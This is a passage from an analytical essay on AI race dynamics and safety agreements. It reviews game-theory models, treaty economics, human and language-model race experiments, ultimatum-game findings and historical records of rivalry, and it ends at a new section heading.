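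In another of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster on each attempt is below about 17%. Above that, the laggard may hold back. So an advance in safety research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could lead the laggard to deploy a dangerous system it had been too frightened to use.

### Releasing early and waiting for others

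Commercial rivals may also delay release so that someone else can find out whether the product is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. Neither firm starts behind, but one that waits while its rival releases becomes a late entrant. The rival keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half, and the late entrant gets the remaining 1 − k.

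Suppose each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and releasing an unsafe one costs a firm ten times what a safe one would earn in a period. Releasing now then has an expected value of 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. If private testing would reveal any problem and both periods count equally, the firms would jointly do best by waiting. But if their products are similar enough that there is an 88% chance both are safe, a firm that goes first gains 0.88(k − 0.5) from raising its share of the later market from 0.5 to k.

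If a late entrant would keep less than about 39% of the market, the gain from releasing early exceeds the expected loss, so both firms release early. If it would keep more than about 44%, both wait. Between those figures, each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this range to fear of missing out, meaning that a firm willing to wait alongside its rival doesn't want to be the only one waiting.

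When testing is less reliable, firms can instead wait too long to release. If the two products are very similar, one firm's release reveals whether the other's is safe, so each would like the other to go first. Both may then wait even when they would jointly gain from releasing and learning from the results. An outsider could think such a developer had given up when it was waiting to learn from a competitor's release.

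### Which prediction fits which developer

Whether a developer that is behind takes risks depends largely on whether doing so would make it faster, and that depends on what is slowing it down. Skipping pre-release tests can save weeks for a lab with a finished model, but it saves very little for a lab that can't get chips, because testing isn't why that lab is behind. Exclusion from compute could therefore cause intense resentment and still give a developer little reason to cut safety during training. The developer would have more reason to cut it at release, when a few weeks can decide which company wins a customer.

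Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). Whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI's arrival ends in catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. On their account, restricting compute should therefore delay AGI, but it won't reliably make the eventual winner more careful.

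Where taking risks does speed up development, a developer's behaviour depends on how far behind it is and how much it costs to stay in the race. A developer that is close behind has a real chance of overtaking, so it will compete hard and may be tempted to take risks. One that is far behind will probably quit if it has to keep paying for compute and the leader can protect its lead. It may carry on if a government or a rich parent company pays for the compute, because it is then more like the laggard in the moratorium model, which loses almost nothing by trying. State-backed developers may therefore be harder to discourage than start-ups.

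Grievance affects a developer's choices mainly through what it expects to keep if it loses. A lab that could still rent compute, sell to its existing customers and use the winner's technology has less reason to gamble than one that expects to lose all three. But exclusion also puts a developer further behind, and one that funds itself gives up if it falls far enough behind. Partial exclusion is therefore more worrying than total exclusion, which might make a bitter company stop competing at the frontier, because it can leave a company just as bitter with enough chips to continue.

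## Models of safety agreements: who joins, who stays and who breaks them

The lab employees who called for a slowdown in July 2026 acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Players who meet only once therefore all press on. If labs expect to face the same choice repeatedly, an agreement may hold, because a lab that breaks it knows its rivals may stop holding back too.

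### How patient a member must be

In the harshest version of this threat, one breach ends the agreement for good. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that such a threat can sustain cooperation among players who care enough about the future. How much they must care depends on three payoffs. Let C now stand for what a developer gets in each round when everyone keeps the agreement, D for what it gets in the round when it alone breaks the agreement, and P for what it gets in every round after the breakdown. Its patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a payoff one round away is worth δ times as much to it as the same payoff now.

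Keeping the agreement forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C / (1 − δ). Breaking it is worth D now and P from then on, or D + δP / (1 − δ). The developer has no reason to break the agreement if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from a breach. The bottom is that gain plus the loss in each later round.

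With C = 3, D = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If unequal terms give one developer only C = 2, its threshold rises to 0.75, so it may defect where a better-treated member with the same patience would not. But if the developer is also short of chips, it may be unable to do much with a breach. If that cuts D to 3, its threshold falls back to 0.5. A single exclusion can therefore give a developer a motive to defect and also remove the means. The developer is then worse off and probably angrier, but it needs no more patience than a contented member to keep to the agreement.

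As with Powell's condition, the effect depends on how much compute the challenge takes. If the breach is hiding a safety incident, D stays at 5 and the threshold stays at 0.75.

A developer's patience depends partly on its finances. A start-up with a 30% chance of going bankrupt before the next round can't have a δ above 0.7, however far-sighted its founders are. It would keep an agreement with equal terms but break one with unequal terms. The threshold for staying also depends on the outside option, P. If the aggrieved developer would also get 2 without any agreement, its threshold rises to 1 and no amount of patience is enough to keep it in the agreement.

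Members may also be unwilling to end an agreement forever over one breach. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, analyses temporary punishment. In a game with the same balance of gains and losses as our first example, a three-round punishment raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.54, and a two-round one raises it to about 0.62. The aggrieved developer is much harder to deter with temporary punishment. It gains 3 from a breach and loses only 1 in each round of punishment, so three rounds or fewer would never deter it.

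The notes also show that cooperation breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in the final round, so everyone defects then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Labs that expect one of them to win the race outright on a foreseeable date would have this problem. Even patient players may never cooperate, because defecting is the best reply when each expects the others to defect.

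### Why broad agreements ask for little

In the models so far, a breach ends the agreement for everyone. But if a developer stays out or leaves, the others may keep to the agreement, and it can then benefit from their restraint without restraining itself. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994). He examined what countries can achieve when no outside authority can enforce their promises.

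Barrett later worked through an example with ten identical countries in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts, but all ten benefit from them. Each country outside the treaty cuts only as much as is best for itself. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each member cuts more as the treaty grows.

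| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country is indifferent between joining the treaty and staying out, and Barrett assumes it joins. A fourth country gets a payoff of 6,200 if it stays out and 5,600 if it joins, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves a small part of what all ten countries could have achieved together. If all ten did join, any of them could raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

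A country considering leaving has good reason to doubt any threat by the other nine to tear up the treaty. If they did, the leaver would fall to 3,800 and regret leaving, but the nine would also fall, from 16,600 to 3,800. In Barrett's model, they respond only as far as their own interests dictate, by cutting somewhat less. With many members, this punishment is too mild to keep anyone in. Barrett again found that treaties can do little in the second model of the 1994 paper, where the countries meet repeatedly but can renegotiate after a breach, which rules out punishments they would all rather cancel.

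Many countries will sign a treaty if it requires little more than they would have done anyway. Barrett suspects that this explains even the Montreal Protocol, the much-admired treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of the same report, US officials estimated that complying would cost their country $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country joined.

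Results from later models are only a little more encouraging. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review three decades of these models and report that stable treaties typically have two or three members, with a maximum of four in one common version. One model in which countries differed produced large treaties, but only if they included countries with little to contribute. In their own example, Grabisch and colleagues found that charging countries a fee for leaving can make the stable group larger.

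The small numbers are encouraging for AI because there are few frontier labs. But staying out may be more tempting than in Barrett's example, since an outsider can take its rivals' customers as well as benefit from the safety they provide. The danger from AI may also depend mostly on whoever is furthest ahead, whereas every country's pollution adds to the total. If so, an agreement could work without a lab that is years behind, but a single outsider able to overtake the members could ruin it.

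### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model built around a danger of this kind to examine when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. They published the paper in September, the same month Anthropic's chief executive proposed pacing the frontier.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. The other firm's capability does not affect the risk.

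Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Development costs nothing. Pacing means moving along the safety threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

Fudenberg and Koh define the hazard of racing, h, as the constant level of danger that would make a race from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the real one. Their main result concerns strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, not on who did what earlier.

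| Hazard of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| h between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The cutoffs compare growth with danger. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and when h is lower than that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would race. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow down too. Slowing down against a rival that never will is therefore worthwhile only at a higher h. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together than race, but neither can bring that about alone, which is the situation the lab employees described in July.

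With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the firms compete more fiercely for the same customers, so that β is 1.5, the lower cutoff drops to 0.25 and the upper one stays where it was. Harsher rivalry widens the range in which both firms would like to pace, but it doesn't make either more willing to go first. (This comparison holds exactly if the danger is the same at every distance above the threshold. Otherwise h changes with β too.)

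In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it draws level. The leader chooses its best response, which can be to pace along the threshold if it is already there, or to pause if it is above it. Once they are level, the two firms pace together. In one example, the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. At g = 0.5, the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time, and neither firm causes any danger during that time or later.

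The leader agrees to give up its lead because permanent safety follows. If it expected the follower to keep racing after catching up, it would race as well. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that waiting would then be worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing from the start would be worth 0.3448. The difference is small but enough to break the arrangement. The leader also refuses to wait if capabilities are already so far above the threshold that it would lose too much by waiting.

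Most actual proposals for a slowdown would probably keep lagging developers behind the leaders, at least at first. A developer that resents being behind has more reason to accept Fudenberg and Koh's version, in which it gives up nothing until it catches up. But they assume that both firms have the same top speed, and a lab that can't buy chips would gain little from permission to race.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience each make pacing easier to sustain, but none of them guarantees it. When the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves at close to the firms' top speed.

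Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that remember each other's conduct and threaten to race forever after a breach. If the danger never exceeds (1 − g)α, level firms can pace permanently if and only if each of them does at least as well from pacing as from racing, at every level of capability they would reach. The firms' profits may differ, so there can be no agreement if even one firm would do better in a race. The threat to race is more believable than the threat by Barrett's nine countries to tear up their treaty, because once one firm races, racing is the other's best reply.

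### When a breach stays hidden

Labs use their best AI systems internally before releasing them, so rivals may learn of a breach late. Another version of the model adds a fixed lag before capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger. A firm can then race for the whole lag while its rival keeps to the slower pace. The lead it builds is permanent because both firms race at the same speed afterwards.

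Suppose h is a constant 0.9, the firms discount the future at a rate of 3 per unit of time, and the other numbers are as before. Pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival can respond at once and 0.417 if it never finds out. The two options are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, by which time the cheat is 0.3 ahead. Pacing can survive shorter lags but not longer ones. It fails at any lag if h is below the lower cutoff and can survive any lag if h is above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the lab.

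But better detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can't restart once it stops, and that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. If trust is very low, both race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, both might stop immediately, but with faster detection a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped first. Each may then wait for the other. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

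Monitoring also costs money, and there is a limit to what members will pay for it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, one six months behind the other. Its example values cooperation at 2.5 for each country, an unanswered breach at 3.2 and an open race at 1. A 32% chance of catching a breach in time is enough to deter it, because a country that is caught loses so much. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a secret programme would need to overtake the frozen leader falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 after two years. As that time shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more, and after about 19 months it costs more than cooperation is worth. Gan chose these values for illustration, so the 19 months isn't a forecast.

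Gan also finds that no amount of monitoring deters a breach if a race is extremely dangerous. With an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather go on waiting than restart its own programme after discovering a breach. The follower knows this, so it is not deterred until safety research has made a race less dangerous.

### What might keep an aggrieved member in

The repeated-game formula gives a rough way to compare remedies. The table's starting case is the developer that has poor terms but enough chips to profit from a breach. All the payoffs are invented.

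| Arrangement | C | D | P | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Looser limits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Share of profits, paid in advance | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Compute handed over for good | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Rivals notice a breach in half the time | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Fine of 2 for a breach | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sanctions on a member that leaves | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.60 |

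Looser limits for developers that are behind raise those developers' C directly but leave the leaders worse off. If the leaders' C falls from 3 to 2.5 as a result, their threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.63, so a concession that satisfies one member can cause the agreement to lose another.

A share of the profits also raises C, but paying it in advance runs into Powell's commitment problem and raises D as well. Paying it at the end of each round, after an inspection, lowers the threshold to 0.5. The 1911 treaty on North Pacific fur seals combined a share of the profits with verification and the threat of breakdown, among only four parties. Russia and the United States gave part of their harvest to Canada and Japan, which stopped hunting at sea. Any member could search suspect ships, and a violation could end the whole treaty.

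Payments are less useful when nothing makes the rich members pay. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that payments by themselves have almost no effect on what a self-enforcing treaty can achieve. Under the Montreal Protocol, payments turned the problem of getting rich countries to cut emissions into the problem of getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs.

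Sharing compute is the riskiest remedy in the table. Chips raise C, but if a developer keeps them after a breach, they also raise D and P, and the threshold can end up higher than before. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The pause can't begin at Gan's original monitoring cost, but it can at half that cost. Renting compute to the laggard through a data centre that others can switch off would be safer, though it might do less to resolve the grievance, since the laggard would still depend on its rivals.

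*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models labs that share intellectual property. It finds that this cooperation raises total expected damage if it speeds up development and nobody charges the labs for the extra danger.

Verification changes how long the developer collects D. If rivals take L rounds to notice a breach, the condition becomes

δᴸ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

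For the aggrieved developer, detection after two rounds instead of one raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.87, and detection after half a round lowers it to 0.56. Faster detection does not change C, or reduces it slightly if members share the cost of inspections. The developer is still treated badly, but it has less to gain from breaking the agreement.

A fine lowers D and so affects the threshold in the same way as the chip shortage did. But a fine for breaking an agreement has no effect on a developer that never joined, and it may deter one that isn't sure it can comply from joining. Barrett points out that sanctions on outsiders can change the decision to join, because once enough others have joined, each country prefers to be inside. The Montreal Protocol, for example, banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the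 imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. A developer that already sees an agreement as a club for incumbents is unlikely to find them legitimate.

A common objection to concessions is that they reward threats to leave. If complaining brings looser limits, every member has a reason to complain and to improve its outside option, say by stockpiling chips, so that others take the complaint seriously. If the aggrieved developer raises its P from 1 to 1.5, its threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and the others have to offer more to keep it. They can't easily tell how much of a complaint is bluff, just as Powell's satisfied state doesn't know how much a war would hurt its rival.

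How credible a threat to leave is depends on what the remaining members would do afterwards. If the agreement would collapse, a sufficiently patient developer with C = 2 and P = 1 would lose by leaving, so the others can disregard its threat. If the others would keep restraining themselves, as the countries in Barrett's model do, the developer may gain by leaving, which makes its threat credible.

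Members could reduce the problem by writing the concession into the agreement at the start and tying it to something inspectors can measure, such as a developer's distance from the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the follower may race only until it catches up, and it can't extend this permission by threatening to leave. But this rule favours whoever appears to be behind, so a lab that has nearly caught up would have a reason to hide its best model.

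## Laboratory experiments on falling behind and unfair shares

Researchers can put people in a simplified race, pay them by results and see what they choose when they fall behind, though nobody can run a controlled trial on AI companies to find out which of the race models is right. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on one such race, run online with pairs of participants.

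### A race between two people

Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who finished level split it.

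At the end of the race, the winner risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk, and losers faced none. The table shows each player's expected points if both made the same choice in every round, followed by what players actually chose from the second round on.

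| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe share of actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when two players who always chose it could expect to earn almost nothing. One likely reason is that a single extra Unsafe choice was enough to win the prize. In the most dangerous group, a player who made only that one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race ran a 10% risk of a setback.

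Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and a person's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The 10% group, which they added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the other two. Their findings about rivals and position come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data, so these findings are more likely to have arisen by chance.

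That analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people followed their rivals. In the fullest model, when a player had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607), enough to raise an even chance to about 65%. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to use, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

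This response to the rival is the closest thing to grievance in the experiment. The model already accounts for how far ahead or behind a player is, so people were reacting to more than their position. They may have resented the rival's choice, or they may have expected the rival to choose Unsafe again, which would give even a player without resentment a reason to act.

### Why the winners took more risks

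The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player was less likely to choose Unsafe next the further ahead they were (a coefficient of −0.296 per step of lead, p = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant if the model leaves out each player's first choice of the race (−0.238, p = 0.113). Combining the fullest model's coefficients also implies that the effect changes direction depending on what happened in the previous round.

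| Previous round | Effect of each step of lead on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | × 0.74 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | × 1.19 |
| Both chose Unsafe | × 1.23 |

Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. The evidence that a player's own last choice changes the effect of a lead (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence that leaders are careful after both players choose Safe.

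*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data, found that winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points on average. This follows from the arithmetic of the game, so it doesn't contradict the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. With only two speeds, a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Over nine rounds, for example, a player who chooses Unsafe six times moves 12 steps, while one who chooses it four times moves 11.

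The same arithmetic affects every estimate of what a lead does. Bold players build up leads and stay bold, so leading looks like a cause of risk-taking even if it makes people a little more careful. Accounting for a player's first choice, a rough measure of boldness, shifts the estimated effect of a lead towards caution, as we would expect if boldness were hiding part of the effect. Falling behind may well push people towards risk, but this experiment can't establish it, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to be behind, and players fell behind by being more careful than their rivals.

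The game also rewards losing in a way that AI development does not. In the 90% group, a player who stayed half a step behind an always-Unsafe rival could expect 16.6 points at no risk, while one who matched the rival from the start could expect 6.8. A lab that finishes second can still be harmed if the winner's AI causes a disaster.

### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham and colleagues ran the race with seven language models, each playing against itself. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. It was 56% for people.

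The models played differently from people in ways the averages hide, even though GPT-5.4-nano resembles people on that measure. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. The human participants used all eleven, while every Opus 5 sequence fell into two of them and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people's choices at every risk level ranged from nearly always Safe to nearly always Unsafe.

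The rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice. It was also the best predictor for Sonnet 5, but it was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on the model's position in the race.

Pham and colleagues then ran races of three, four and five companies with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 87% of the time when last and 84% when leading, so position hardly mattered. Adding companies didn't steadily increase risk-taking. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time overall with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five.

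One sentence in the prompt affected the models' choices much more than their position did. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as keen on risk instead of averse to it, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. When the executive was described as most keen on risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks in the lead than in last place (63% against 50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because Unsafe choices create leads, the same difficulty as in the human experiment.

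It isn't clear that a model playing this game understands it. Pham and colleagues checked this most closely with a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its answers were right 97% of the time when it was asked to recall the rules, but only 22% of the time when it had to work out how a move would change the race. Language models would be a cheap way to run thousands of races between aggrieved companies. But a model that follows one line about temperament so closely would probably also follow one about having been wronged, and we would then learn very little about how people react to unfair treatment.

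### Paying to reject an unfair share

Experiments on unfairness are much older than experiments on AI races. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second person, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

Real responders in ultimatum games often reject small offers. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. They were more likely to reject smaller shares. *Social preferences across different populations*, another meta-analysis of such games, found that most responders turn down offers of 20% or less.

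Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 has a grievance but is not dissatisfied in Powell's sense. The responder challenges despite holding a 20% share (q) and expecting nothing from a challenge (p − c). If developers behaved like this, a lab might break a safety agreement it would have gained by keeping, simply because it found the terms insulting. The race models cover that case only where a developer cares about its rival's success for its own sake.

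Responders react to how an unequal division came about, not only to having less than the other person. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) varied what else the proposer could have offered, and responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on the alternatives. An offer of $2 looks greedy if the proposer could have split the money evenly, but almost generous if the only alternative was to offer nothing. Rejection rates also depend on whether a person or a random draw chose the division. These results are the best experimental evidence that grievance matters separately from position.

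Outside options make agreement harder. In *Outside Options and Social Comparison in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Knez and Camerer (1995) had proposers divide $10 with each of two responders. One responder would get $2 for rejecting an offer, and the other $4. Responders rejected about half of all offers, and the rate didn't fall over five trials. Knez and Camerer think each side interpreted the amount being divided in its own favor. A responder who could get $4 by refusing might think only the money above $4 was up for division, while the proposer thought the whole $10 was. Half the responders also demanded more when they knew that other responders were getting better offers. Members of an AI safety agreement would have both problems, since labs differ in what they could do alone and can see some of one another's terms.

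Companies may be less willing than individuals to give up money to punish unfairness. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when the sum was larger, and a frontier lab may have billions of dollars at stake. A chief executive also answers to investors, who may not share the anger. Responders' behaviour also varied between regions, and greater generosity doesn't always help. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* describes how responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift creates an obligation that is hard to meet.

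### Rejecting a generous offer

People also reject good offers when they expect worse ones later. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the commitment problem that Powell described, in which a rising player can't commit to staying generous. Two students divided $1 in each round. Player A made an offer, and player B could accept it or force a lottery for that dollar and all later ones, which cost each player 20 cents. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% from then on, so B knew that A was about to become much stronger.

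Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue after each round, which was 30% for one group and 70% for the other. At 70%, the game lasts 3.3 rounds on average, and B should reject any first offer. Forcing the lottery immediately is worth about $2.13 to B, while accepting an offer of the whole dollar is worth about $1.56, because B gets $1 now but can expect only about 24 cents in each later round. At 30%, the future matters less, and B should accept any offer of 73 cents or more.

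Each group had 36 students, who played two sets of games, facing each of the others in their session once per set. In the second set, B players rejected 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it wasn't, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). The difference was clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, with 61% rejected when the game was likely to continue and 35% when it wasn't. The difference was smaller in the first set, so students seem to have learned the logic by playing.

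Tingley attributes the difference to incentives rather than spite or a sense of fairness. That seems right, because the students were refusing most of the money available. But incentives don't explain everything, since even when the game was likely to be short, students rejected over a third of offers that were close to or above what they should have accepted. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) reports a separate experiment, with a different model, that also found more risky conflict when the future mattered more.

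A leading lab that sees a rival gaining on it is in player B's position and might refuse a safety agreement even on excellent terms. A longer future would make refusal more likely, although it helps labs keep an agreement in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Separating grievance from position

None of these experiments tests whether an aggrieved developer would break a safety agreement. The race experiments vary the risk and record players' positions, but they don't vary why someone is behind. The ultimatum experiments vary how a person came to have a poor share, but they have no race or safety rule. Players in both kinds of experiment never sign an agreement that they can later keep or break.

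An experimenter could fill the gap by starting one player in each pair 2 steps behind. If that player always chose Unsafe and the leader always chose Safe, the laggard would draw level after four rounds and pass the leader in the fifth, so even the shortest race would leave time to catch up. Every laggard would have the same deficit and could win the same prize. Only the source of the deficit would differ between groups:

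- Chance: a computer picks the laggard at random.
- A rival: the other player imposes the deficit, having had the option of an even start.
- A rule: the head start goes to whoever registered first, much as a licensing system might favour incumbents.

Before learning about the deficit, both players would agree to report each of their Unsafe choices, at a cost of 1 point per report. Each report would reduce the chance of an accident that wiped out both players' earnings. The agreement would not limit speed, so the experimenter could tell defection (failing to report) from racing harder (choosing Unsafe more often). Players could also leave the race at any time for a fixed payment.

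Players need to enter the agreement before learning that they are behind. Otherwise the most aggrieved might stay out, and the experiment would measure defection only among the more contented. To measure refusal to join, a separate set of pairs could learn about the deficit first and then decide whether to enter the agreement.

The group with a hostile rival needs one more precaution. If the rival chose to impose the deficit, the laggard may take that as a sign that the rival will stop reporting, and stop reporting for that reason. To prevent this, a computer could make the rival's remaining moves according to a plan both players had seen, while the rival kept any winnings. The laggard could still hurt the person responsible for the deficit, but that person's earlier choice would no longer help the laggard predict the rival's moves.

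This experiment would have to be larger than the human race experiment, which 340 people completed. If 40% of laggards broke the agreement in one group and 60% in another, the experimenter would need about 95 laggards per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 40% and 50%, the experimenter would need about 385 laggards per group, or roughly 2,300 participants across the three groups, counting each laggard's rival.

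If the rule group defected more than the chance group, that would suggest that chip controls and licences could make developers more likely to break their promises, even when they set a developer back no further than bad luck would have. If defection rose only when a rival was responsible, a lab that lost its chips to a competing cloud company would be more likely to break its promises than one that lost them to a government.

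## Records of states, cartels and self-regulating industries

Nobody has run that experiment, but states and companies have made agreements with their rivals for more than a century, and researchers have tallied how those agreements ended. The members had far more at stake than players in a laboratory game. But none of them was an AI developer, and some of the comparisons are closer than others.

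### Military build-ups and war

Testing Organski's theory requires a measure of dissatisfaction that doesn't depend on whether a war broke out. If researchers called a state dissatisfied whenever it had attacked or threatened the leader, they would find dissatisfied states behind most attacks, but only because of how they had defined the term. Likewise, if we call an AI lab aggrieved because it broke a safety pledge, we learn nothing from finding that aggrieved labs break pledges.

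Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, looked at armaments instead. They treated a challenger as committed to changing the status quo if its military build-up was extraordinary and exceeded the dominant state's. They also argued that the world contains many hierarchies, so minor powers can have a local leader and a local challenger. Among the great powers and a selection of minor ones, war was significantly more likely when the two sides reached parity, and when the challenger was arming faster than the leader.

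This supports Organski's second condition, but an arms build-up is only loosely connected to a grievance. A state may arm because it fears an attack, and a bitter state that can't afford weapons won't show up in the data. The measure is closer to what Rauch calls will to power. Among AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be unusually fast growth in spending on compute. By that standard, Anthropic would count as more dissatisfied than OpenAI, and both as more dissatisfied than a start-up that has just lost its chips.

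A later analysis of more than 571,000 observations, covering nearly every pair of states between 1821 and 2001, found that the revisionist state does not usually provoke a power-transition war. That fits Powell's argument that a leading state may attack first when it is losing ground. But the analysis used measures of power and distance and did not measure dissatisfaction separately, so it doesn't settle whether dissatisfaction makes war more likely than parity alone does.

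### Leaving international organisations

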